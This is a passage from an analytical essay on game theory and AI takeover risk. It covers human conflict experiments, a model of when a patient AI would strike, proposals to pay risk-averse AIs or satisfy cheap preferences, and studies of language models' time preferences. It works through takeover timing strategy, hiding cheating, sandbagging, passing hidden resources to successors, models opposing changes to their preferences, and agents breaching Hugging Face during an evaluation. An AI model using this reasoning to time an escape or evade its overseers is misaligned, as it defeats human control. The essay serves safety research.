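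An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, with the same three chances of continuing, found the opposite. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reported that students playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperated 9 percent of the time in single-round games and 38 percent of the time when the chance of another round was 0.75. Students cooperated less in games with a known number of rounds, equal to the average length of the games with a random end, so the increase came from the possibility of future punishment and not merely from playing more rounds.

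Dal Bó's students also responded to fairly small differences in the payoffs. In one version of his game, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ, the chance of continuing, is at least about 0.45. In the other, δ has to be at least about 0.54. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of cases in the first version, where the theory allowed cooperation, and in less than 3 percent in the second, where it did not.

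Students in Dal Bó's experiment could respond to a defection in the next round. In the experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, the loser had no further moves, and two students who settled in the first round could not reconsider later. This second experiment therefore didn't test what people do when they also have a reputation to protect, though it is good evidence that they respond to the value of a lasting victory.

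### What carries over to AI

The students' situation differs from a takeover because both students could expect to gain more by fighting than by settling. When the chance of another round was 0.5, each could expect 55 points from a fight and 40 from a settlement. People whom an AI might disempower would not have an even chance of ruling the AI instead. A student who chose to fight also knew that the other might win, so the choice reveals little about willingness to harm someone for a one-sided gain. The results provide no direct evidence about how AI systems behave, since the players were students competing for about $30.

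The temptation to fight also has a different source. In the experiment, settling gave each student half of the prize, which was worth as much on average as an even chance of winning all of it, so fighting would have gained them nothing if arms had been free. An AI might get much less from cooperation than it could expect to win by force. Suppose it receives 5 out of a prize of 100 in each period, has a 50 percent chance of taking the whole prize by force and spends nothing on arms. Even if the fight destroyed the first period's entire prize, the AI would do better by fighting at any δ above 0.1. In terms of the takeover example, qv is 50 and c is 5.

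In McBride and Skaperdas's theory, the side with less could bargain for a larger share, which its opponent would grant to avoid a war. Such a deal would be hard to arrange with an AI, because its owners may not know how strong it is, may not want to reward it for refraining from a takeover, and cannot be sure that it would stop asking for more.

Peace between an AI and its operators may also require continuing effort from both. An AI that wants to remain able to resist may have to spend computing time hiding its plans or protecting copies of itself, while the operators pay for monitoring and security. Each side could end its own effort by permanently defeating the other. Patience could therefore make people more willing to shut down an AI for the same reason that it makes the AI more willing to seize control.

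McBride and Skaperdas argue that adversaries could reduce the cost and likelihood of war by building institutions that can enforce limits on arms. They expect more patient parties to have more reason to invest in such institutions, so patience might also help remove the conditions that make it dangerous. For AI systems, the equivalent would be reliable ways for each side to check what the other was doing. If such checks reduced the cost of arms in the experiment from 30 to 3 for each side, the level of patience that leads to war would rise from one third to 30/36, or about 0.83. That level would remain below 1 as long as peace required any continuing expense that victory would end.

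## The risk of failure and the option to wait

In the takeover example, a very patient AI with a 5 percent chance of success prefers to cooperate, because it would lose all its later income if the attempt failed. This protects people only if its chances stay at 5 percent. An AI that expects to grow stronger can cooperate now and try later, and the more patient it is, the less it loses by waiting.

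Saklakov leaves the option to wait out of his model. Because a takeover always succeeds and carries a fixed penalty, the AI gains nothing by waiting and confronts people either immediately or never. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI's chances improved with time. The shipping system did not have this option either, because engineers were about to patch the flaw.

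### A simple model of timing

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real system. Suppose cooperation pays the AI nothing in itself, and the AI cooperates only so that its operators keep it running. If it waits t years before trying to seize control, its chance of success is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t),

which is 39 percent after one year, 63 percent after two and 92 percent after five. A failed attempt leaves it with nothing. It discounts the future at a rate of r per year, and while it waits it faces a hazard of h per year that its operators shut it down or replace it.

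Each year of waiting improves the odds, but it also reduces the value of the prize through discounting and exposes the AI to replacement. The AI should therefore strike when the growth rate of its odds has fallen to r + h. That growth rate is 0.5/(e^(0.5t) − 1), so the AI strikes after

t = 2 ln(1 + 0.5/(r + h))

years, when its chance of success is 0.5/(0.5 + r + h).

| r | h | Strikes after | Odds at that time | Chance it is still running | Overall chance of takeover |
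|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 years | 45% | 89% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.4 years | 82% | 71% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.5 years | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 years | 33% | 45% | 15% |

The first two rows differ only in patience. In this model, greater patience delays the AI's attempt to seize control by more than two years but doesn't prevent it. The delay gives operators more time to replace the AI, but the patient AI is still more likely than the impatient one to end up in control.

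An AI with nothing to lose would strike at the same time whatever the size of the prize, so the prize does not appear in the formula. Halving the AI's odds of success at every date would not change the timing either, because the odds would still grow at the same rate.

Paying the AI to cooperate changes when it strikes. Suppose it receives c per year while it cooperates and v per year after a successful takeover, with r = 0.01 and a hazard of 0.1 in both cases. If c is a tenth of v, the AI strikes after 3.6 years instead of 3.4. If c is half of v, it waits 4.8 years. Its chance of success approaches certainty over time, so an attempt eventually becomes worthwhile unless c is at least as large as v. But if good security kept that chance below 30 percent forever, an AI that received half of v would never strike. The AI is therefore only waiting to strike if its chance of success will eventually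 exceed c/v.

### More time, but weaker evidence

Overseers can use the extra time to improve security or examine the system, but they learn less from its good behavior. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity, and that such a system is equally likely to be the impatient kind in the table's first row or the patient kind in the second. After two years without an incident, they can rule out the impatient kind, which would have acted already, and the chance that the system is waiting falls to about 11 percent. It stays there until 3.4 years have passed, because until then a patient plotter would behave just as well as a system that isn't waiting.

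Overseers might respond by replacing their systems often. In the table's last row, a system lasts one year on average, and a patient AI strikes after about ten months with poor odds of success. A known replacement date can have a larger effect. The AI in the third row would normally wait 6.5 years, but if it knew its operators would replace it after exactly two years, it would strike just before then, with a 63 percent chance of success.

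Frequent replacement leads systems to attempt takeover sooner, but it still makes people safer in this model. Raising h from 0.1 to 1 reduces the overall chance of takeover from 58 percent to 15 percent, because operators replace more than half of the systems before those systems attempt takeover, and most attempts fail. This benefit depends on each new system starting from nothing. If a system could pass hidden resources to its successor, the successor would start with better odds. If the system also expected its successor to share its goals, it would have little reason to hurry.

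Improving security can also hasten an attempt. If the AI expects its odds of success to fall, it has no reason to wait, so it will either make the attempt now or not at all. Operators therefore have a reason not to announce major security improvements before introducing them.

### When an AI would rather cooperate

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that the basic AI drives, computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's version of instrumental convergence, are less threatening in such systems than in a very powerful AI, because such systems are less likely to win a conflict and have less reason to start one.

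His analysis compares how much the AI values three outcomes: cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 20 and failure 0. It then prefers to fight only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If people can raise the value of cooperation to 60, the AI needs a chance above 60 percent. More generally, it fights when

q > (value of cooperation − value of failure)/(value of success − value of failure).

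If failure is worth nothing and the income from control would last as long as the income from cooperation, the choice reduces to the earlier comparison of qv with c, and patience does not affect the required q. The required q then depends only on how much the AI wants what it would gain from control and how much it gets without control.

If people cannot make AI systems that are reliably safe, Shulman suggested both that developers build systems whose demands can be satisfied with few resources and that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what such a system gets from cooperation and what it could get by force. Two proposals from 2026 develop these ideas in detail. One is to train AI systems to be averse to risk, and the other is to satisfy the preferences they already have that take little to satisfy.

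### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

Patience and caution are different traits, and an agent can have either without the other. Choosing between a certain $40 today and a certain $100 next year tests an agent's patience. Choosing between a certain $40 and a 50 percent chance of $100, both paid today, tests its attitude to risk. The AI systems in the calculations so far were risk-neutral: they valued a 50 percent chance of ten units as much as five units for certain.

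Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to prefer a sure $40 to a gamble worth more on average, because a risk-neutral AI would demand too much in exchange for cooperating. If it wants paperclips and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. It might not believe such an offer, and if people did hand over that much, it might be able to use those resources to seize the rest.

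A risk-averse AI gets less and less value from each additional unit of resources. In Forethought's main example, the AI's utility is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. A sure $40 has a utility of 0.33, and a half-chance of $100 has 0.32, so it takes the $40. Since utility never exceeds 1, a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay what they promise. Even then, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it were 90 percent sure of being paid, about $81 would do.

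Risk aversion changes the comparison of qv with c. A few hundred dollars brings the AI's utility close to its maximum, so it hardly matters how much larger v is. The AI attempts a takeover only if it thinks success is more likely than payment, or nearly as likely when the payment is small. The payment is essential because a risk-averse AI that gained nothing from cooperating would have nothing to lose by attempting a takeover.

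Patience makes such an AI cheaper to pay. Forethought calculates that $394 of present value equals a wage of about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and about 1 cent a day at 1 percent. The table below shows how an AI with the same utility function would value a promised wage of 10 cents a day if it were 90 percent sure that people would pay. For comparison, a takeover attempt with a 50 percent chance of success has a utility of 0.5.

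| Discount rate per year | Present value of the wage | Utility of cooperating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $73 | 0.47 | attempts a takeover |
| 10% | $365 | 0.88 | cooperates |
| 1% | $3,650 | 0.90 | cooperates |

In this case, only the impatient AI rebels. More patient AI systems give more weight to their future wages. They also give more weight to the future gains from a takeover, but those gains are already so large that the extra weight adds almost nothing to their utility.

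If the AI thought it would last only a year on average and lose its wage afterward, the 10 cents a day would have to rise to at least $1.19 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Continuing the payments after its replacement would avoid this increase. Forethought also suggests paying an AI lump sums for single acts, such as revealing that it has goals its developers did not intend.

Risk aversion could also discourage an AI from sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. Suppose that solving a safety problem would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2 percent of the universe in return for solving it, whereas the risk-averse AI in Forethought's example would require $1.99.

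Developers could make an AI so risk-averse that it tends toward petty defections instead of a decisive one. The example AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. An AI about seven times as risk-averse would steal the $10, because it would care more about the high probability of success than about the larger sum.

Even an AI ten thousand times less risk-averse than the one in the example would accept about $3.94 million instead of a 50 percent chance at the universe, if it were again 51 percent sure of being paid. At a 10 percent discount rate, that sum is equivalent to roughly $1,000 a day, which might be a reasonable price for the work of a very capable system.

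### Where payment might fail

An AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of victory would still rebel despite the payments. In the timing model, its chance of winning passes 90 percent after 4.6 years and 99 percent after 9.2. A risk-averse AI that was 90 percent sure of being paid would therefore wait at least 4.6 years, and one that was 99 percent sure could wait more than nine. Forethought accepts that payments have this limit and proposes that, in the meantime, paid AI systems help align their more powerful successors. For a patient AI, too, the payments mainly delay rebellion, and the length of the delay depends on how much it trusts people to pay.

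An AI has difficulty trusting its developers' offers because they control almost everything it sees, and because people often make fake offers to AI systems. Forethought replies that promises of small payments are easier to believe than promises of large ones, and that developers can build a record of making such payments. The need for trust also makes it harder for outsiders to bribe the AI. If it were 51 percent sure that its developers would pay $394 and no more than 50 percent sure that a rival would pay, it would refuse the rival even if the rival offered the whole universe.

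Another objection concerns AI systems that care about distant outcomes. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and spends its wages on making them. Its actions could affect paperclip production far into the future in ways it cannot predict, so cooperating might also be a gamble. Successfully seizing control would reduce that uncertainty, which a risk-averse AI would like. Forethought argues that this advantage is extremely small and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it.

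A more serious problem is that training might not produce the right kind of risk aversion at all. Developers can offer an AI gambles worth thousands of dollars, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. A system that already had ambitious goals might also make risk-averse choices during training to avoid having its goals changed. Forethought hopes to instill risk aversion before a system understands its situation well enough to do this, and argues that risk aversion is simpler to teach than following complicated instructions.

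Current models seem far from risk-averse enough without such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued gambles about 5 percent below their average payoff at low stakes and about 15 percent below it at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent below. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Even the least risk-averse AI in Forethought's examples would value a 50 percent chance of $10 million at about $0.69 million, 86 percent below the average payoff.

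In the takeover example, reducing the value of the gamble by 15 percent would raise the chance of success that a very patient AI requires from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. The models became more cautious as the stakes rose, which is the direction Forethought wants, but the cause is unclear. They may be copying human attitudes to money or may have learned caution in later training.

There is some evidence that developers can train much stronger risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of an AI with Forethought's utility function. They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as though such a description were always in their context. The training used open-ended situations, while the later tests used menus with explicit probabilities, a format left out of the training. Thornley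 coauthored both this study and the proposal it tests.

On the original menus, the Gemma models learned to choose almost as they did when given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers varied the form of the questions, the best Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 percent correct choices, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original menus. With Gemma, models trained on the menus did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, rejecting gambles that an AI with the intended utility function would accept. In the Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about saving lives or a user's money.

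All four models also became more likely to express a preference for near-term reward. If that reflects a real change in their discount rates, it would partly undermine the proposal, because an impatient AI needs a higher wage. Developers who want to pay AI systems for good behavior would therefore need to measure both traits after training, since changing one may also change the other.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

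Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, starts from preferences that an AI may have acquired by accident, such as wanting a high score on each task. Developers could simply give the AI that score, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. Those scores would not have to affect the version of the model that people use.

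Alex Mallen, who wrote the proposal, compares such preferences to hunger. Most hungry people would steal if they could not eat any other way, but a society that feeds them does not need to cure them of hunger. He applies this to a story by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which developers repeatedly punish an AI for cheating. The AI learns to hide its cheating better or wait for safer opportunities, until it is confident enough to seize permanent control. If the AI had wanted only high scores, the developers might have removed its reason to cheat by giving it those scores.

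Developers would run experiments with real rewards to find a guaranteed payment that the AI valued about as much as a 99 percent chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. Once the AI receives that payment, c is 99 percent of v for these preferences. If the AI is 90 percent sure that developers will keep paying, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89 percent.

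That calculation works best for an AI whose goals are limited to the current task, such as getting a high score on it. An AI that wants a high score on every task for centuries also cares how long the rewards will last. As with the longer-lasting control considered earlier, it might then seize power to protect rewards it already finds satisfactory. Mallen similarly considers an AI hard to satisfy if it wants high scores in order to gain long-term power. He also warns that short-sighted preferences may become longer-term while a system is in use.

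Some AI systems may have both ambitious goals and preferences that developers can easily satisfy. Mallen considers one that is 90 percent motivated by easily provided rewards and 10 percent by ambitious goals. If developers satisfied the easy preferences, the ambitious goals would determine most of the system's remaining choices, though it would still have rewards to lose if developers caught it. Redwood Research therefore recommends satisfying the easy preferences mainly in systems that cannot yet take over and that developers have already checked for ambitious goals.

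The AI may also misjudge its chances. Developers measure its preferences by offering it lotteries with stated odds, but in a real takeover it would have to estimate the odds itself. Mallen notes that current systems often confidently attempt problems that are too hard for them. An overconfident AI might attack when waiting would have served it better. Its attempt would be less likely to succeed, but could still do great damage.

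It is also difficult to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charity donation and a chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, it chose the donation in one trial and declined both options in another. It generally denied having preferences of its own. An AI with hidden preferences might answer the same way if it expected developers to disapprove of those preferences or doubted that developers would provide what they offered.

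Satisfied systems might also put in less effort. An AI that is sure of nearly the maximum score has little to gain from a tenth attempt at fixing a difficult bug. Developers could train it to work hard anyway, but the training might leave it wanting more than they can easily provide. On work that people cannot easily check, such as safety research, satisfaction could instead help, because an AI that was already sure of its score would have less reason to make bad work look good.

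## How much current AI systems care about the future

Optimists such as Thompson and pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares both picture an AI that gives the distant future a lot of weight. It is far from certain that advanced systems will do so. Researchers have begun to measure time preference in today's language models, but most of their results reflect the models' understanding more than their preferences.

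### Long lives, long tasks and frequent replacement

Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because software does not age, but companies often replace a leading model within a year. A system that cares only about its own income and expects replacement after about a year has a hazard of roughly 8 percent a month, so its overall δ is at most 0.92 even if its discount rate r is zero. This risk of replacement reduces the value of a good reputation but not the value of permanent control, which would end the replacements.

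A better reason to expect patience is that developers are training AI systems on increasingly long tasks. A system that works on a project for weeks has to make sacrifices on the first day for the sake of results on the last. It might learn to value later results in general, possibly including those that come after the project ends.

Longer tasks matter even if the system never learns to care about anything beyond them. In the takeover example, suppose the system values every month of its current episode fully and everything afterward at zero. With N months left, cooperating is worth N. An attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth −20 + 5(N − 1), because it costs 20 and the income from control starts a month late. The attempt is the better choice when N is above 6.25. A system with seven months left would therefore try to seize control, even though it gives no weight to anything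 afterward.

The main reason to doubt that current AI systems care much about the future is that training still scores a system only until the episode ends. A language model may also have no settled goals for a discount rate to apply to. It can write as a day trader or as the manager of a forest that will be ready to cut in eighty years, so its apparent patience may be part of the role it is playing.

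### Games with a stated future

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end. With the standard payoffs they used (5, 3, 1 and 0), the grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. In most of their seven tournaments, two language models competed with ten fixed strategies, including the grim trigger. These tournaments started with 24 players, two of each type, who all played one another. After each of five phases, the researchers added players of the more successful types and reduced or eliminated the others.

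The researchers told the language models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. They asked the models to maximize their total score and explain every move. The table gives the cooperation rates of the two newer models. The second column is the highest δ a player could have, since any discounting by the player itself would lower δ.

| Chance of ending after each round | Highest possible δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
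|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. In the tournament with the shortest matches, it almost always defected and grew from two players to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini died out before the third phase. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, played only at the two lower chances of a match ending, 10 and 25 percent. At the higher of these, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63 to 47 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed near 80 percent.

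The models' explanations show the same difference. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations, Gemini mentioned the length of the game about 95 percent of the time and the OpenAI models about 76 percent. In one explanation from the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 percent chance that the match would end, then decided to cooperate because this might build trust if the match continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and cooperation rates also depend on the opponents, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

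Patience can't explain GPT-4o mini's behavior in the shortest matches. Even a player with a discount rate of zero would have a δ of only 0.25, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile. The model seems to have had a general disposition to cooperate, rather like the human sense of honor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. No prize in the tournament was large enough to test how strong that disposition was.

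Gemini's cooperation in the longer matches isn't much evidence about its patience either. When each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, δ = 0.9/(1 + r), so the grim trigger can sustain cooperation for any discount rate r up to 80 percent per round. Players with very different discount rates could therefore behave identically in this game. It is also unclear why a model would discount between rounds that may be only seconds apart.

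### Following a stated discount factor

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* specified the discount factor directly. Nine copies of a language model played a game in which a donor could give up 1 unit so that the recipient received 5. The same pair never met again, so a recipient could not repay a donor, but it could send everyone a message about what the donor had done. A reputation for generosity might therefore bring help from others.

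Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game if the discount factor is at least 0.2, which is the donor's cost divided by the recipient's benefit. Theory therefore predicts defection at 0.1 and allows cooperation at 0.5 and 0.99. The researchers ran each version five times, stopping after 36 rounds, although the models believed the game had no fixed end. The table gives the average share of donors who cooperated.

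| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models followed the theory closely. DeepSeek's reasoning model explained that at 0.1, future losses counted for too little to make giving worthwhile, and that at 0.99, a bad reputation would lose it more than it saved by not giving. When the researchers removed the public messages, all four models in the upper half of the table stopped cooperating even at 0.99. These models seem to have taken into account that patience supports cooperation only if other players can find out who has defected.

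These results don't show that a model has a discount factor of its own. The researchers told the models to maximize their own discounted reward and gave them the discount factor to use. DeepSeek's reasoning model went from never cooperating to always cooperating because that one number in its instructions had changed. Similarly, a student can solve one exam question about an investor with a discount factor of 0.1 and another about an investor with a factor of 0.99 without becoming more patient.

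*EconEvals* (2025) separately tested how well models follow a stated interest rate and what rate they use by default. In one test, each model was told that a user wanted decisions consistent with a given annual rate between 1 and 20 percent. The 15 models in this test chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-5 made essentially no mistakes, whether the stated rate was 1 percent or 20. When no rate was stated, its choices fit a rate of 4.9 percent.

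The ability to adopt a stated discount rate still matters for safety because an operator could describe a far-sighted objective in a system's instructions, and a capable model might pursue it competently. The patience would then come from the operator, who could change it by editing the instructions as long as the system allowed the edit.

### Choices when nobody states a rate

*EconEvals* measured how much 16 models discount the future by default. Researchers asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all but two were at or below 7.5 percent.

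If these rates applied to an AI's own payoffs, its monthly δ would be between 0.99 and 0.997, far above the 0.84 at which the system in the takeover example becomes willing to try for control. The rates would matter more for Thompson's monopolist, who earns a return of about 4.3 percent a year by sparing people when the first haul from plunder is 100. An AI with GPT-5 mini's rate would spare them, but one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would not.

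A good reason not to apply the rates in this way is that an implied rate of about 5 percent may reflect a model's estimate of what the user could earn on the money. Someone who can earn 5 percent in a savings account should take $100 today over $104 in a year, however patient he is, because the $100 will grow to $105. Practical concerns can also look like impatience. The researchers note that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was unusually reluctant to wait one month, may have been allowing for the trouble of arranging a later payment.

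Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums of up to $30,000 delayed by up to five years. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve well and a constant discount factor badly. The hyperbolic curve generally fit larger models better, though the researchers left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

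Hyperbolic discounting gives a payoff n months away the weight 1/(1 + kn), where k measures impatience. With k = 0.1, a payoff ten years away has about 8 percent of its full weight. With a constant monthly discount factor δ of 0.9, it has about 0.0003 percent. Mazeika and colleagues therefore infer that larger models place considerable weight on the long run.

The difference becomes extreme for income that never ends. With a constant δ below 1, an endless income of 1 per period has a finite value. With hyperbolic weights, its value has no upper limit, since

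1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + 1/(1 + 3k) + …

grows without bound. An agent that really discounted in this way, and expected control to last forever, would accept any one-time cost for a lasting increase in income. But the experiment covered only five years, and extending the curve to eternity requires much more evidence. A constant hazard after the takeover would also make the value finite again.

A third set of measurements suggests much less patience in absolute terms. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They report a k of about 0.013 for people and values three to eight times lower for language models. The questionnaire measures delays in days, so a person with this k gives a payoff one year away about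 17 percent of its full weight. The models would give it between 39 and 63 percent, whereas the rates in *EconEvals* imply 89 to 96 percent.

In both studies, language models made fairly patient choices about money, but the estimates of how patient they are differ widely. The studies used different models and different questions. The choices in all of these studies were also hypothetical, so no model received any money or had to wait for it. Even an accurate measure of how a model trades dollars now for dollars later might not apply to computing power, influence or its own survival.

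### How stable the answers are

Several of the larger models gave consistent answers when irrelevant details changed, as a model with a stable discount rate should. *EconEvals* added one of 36 user names to the question, and the name had almost no effect. Differences between models accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in the implied rates. Newer models also tended to fit a single rate more closely than older ones.

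Smaller models were often inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, did not follow the expected pattern of waiting more often as the premium rose and less often as the delay grew. Such a model has no discount rate in the ordinary sense, since no rate would explain its choices.

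The order in which options appear can also affect a small model's choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline for getting results. With deadlines between one and five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, so these choices are poor evidence of patience.

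Of the 30 models that took this test, only some of the most capable chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time: the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. The test measures a skill, the ability to take a deadline into account, but a system needs this skill before we can infer much about its preferences from its choices.

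Instructions and reasoning can also change how patient a model's choices are. *Temporal Preferences in Language models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices after prompts that emphasized the future or the present. DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 3 mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future. The models that handled these instructions correctly also favored the future when deciding for themselves as AI systems. In the experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

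Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's time preference by altering its internal activity. They found parts of the network involved in choosing between short-term and long-term options, then added a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds that the model would favor the long-term option by about 3.4. Stronger intervention made its writing worse. The researchers tested this on one small model and call the evidence suggestive. If the method worked on larger systems, developers could adjust a system's time preference directly, but someone else with access could also make the system more ambitious.

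These results weaken the objection that language models have no settled time preference, but only for the larger models and only for simple questions about money. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates it measured carry over to other situations. A system might use a 5 percent discount rate when advising a client, write code without regard for what happens after the tests pass, and have no preferences about the next century.

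### Consequences after the episode

A direct test of long-run motives would require a system to give up part of its score for an outcome that comes after its current episode. The choices about money did not do this, because a model that picks $130 next year over $100 today loses nothing by its answer, and its episode ends long before the money would arrive. The repeated games did require sacrifices, but the benefits came later in the same game.

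Mazeika and colleagues studied this more directly by asking models about futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed, and estimated how much the models would like each future. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. An AI that acted on this attitude might behave well in training to protect its goals, which is the danger Hubinger and colleagues described. But the models gave up nothing by objecting, and the researchers point out that their results do not show current models actively resisting such changes.

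They also compared models' preferences with how much power different outcomes would give an AI. The models moderately favored outcomes that gave them power without coercion. Larger models strongly opposed coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. This opposition would lower v in the takeover example. But like GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad, these stated preferences are weak evidence of what a model would do with a real opportunity.

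In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored. A system that cares only about its present task could have that motive, so a serious breach is not by itself evidence of long-run goals.

None of these studies varied an AI agent's patience while also offering it an irreversible prize. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that play would continue. In one tournament, Gemini drove nearly all its rivals to extinction, but only through the researchers' rule for replacing players between phases. No model could make a move that eliminated an opponent. The same was true in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*.

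Researchers could give language models the choice that McBride and Skaperdas gave students, between splitting a prize every round and fighting once for all of it. When reputation was at stake, models such as o4-mini cooperated more at higher stated discount factors. In this game they would probably fight more at higher factors, because the same calculation favors fighting. That result would confirm that they can work out when patience favors a decisive defection. To test whether the models are patient themselves, researchers would have to leave the discount factor out of the instructions and offer something the models had already shown a preference for.
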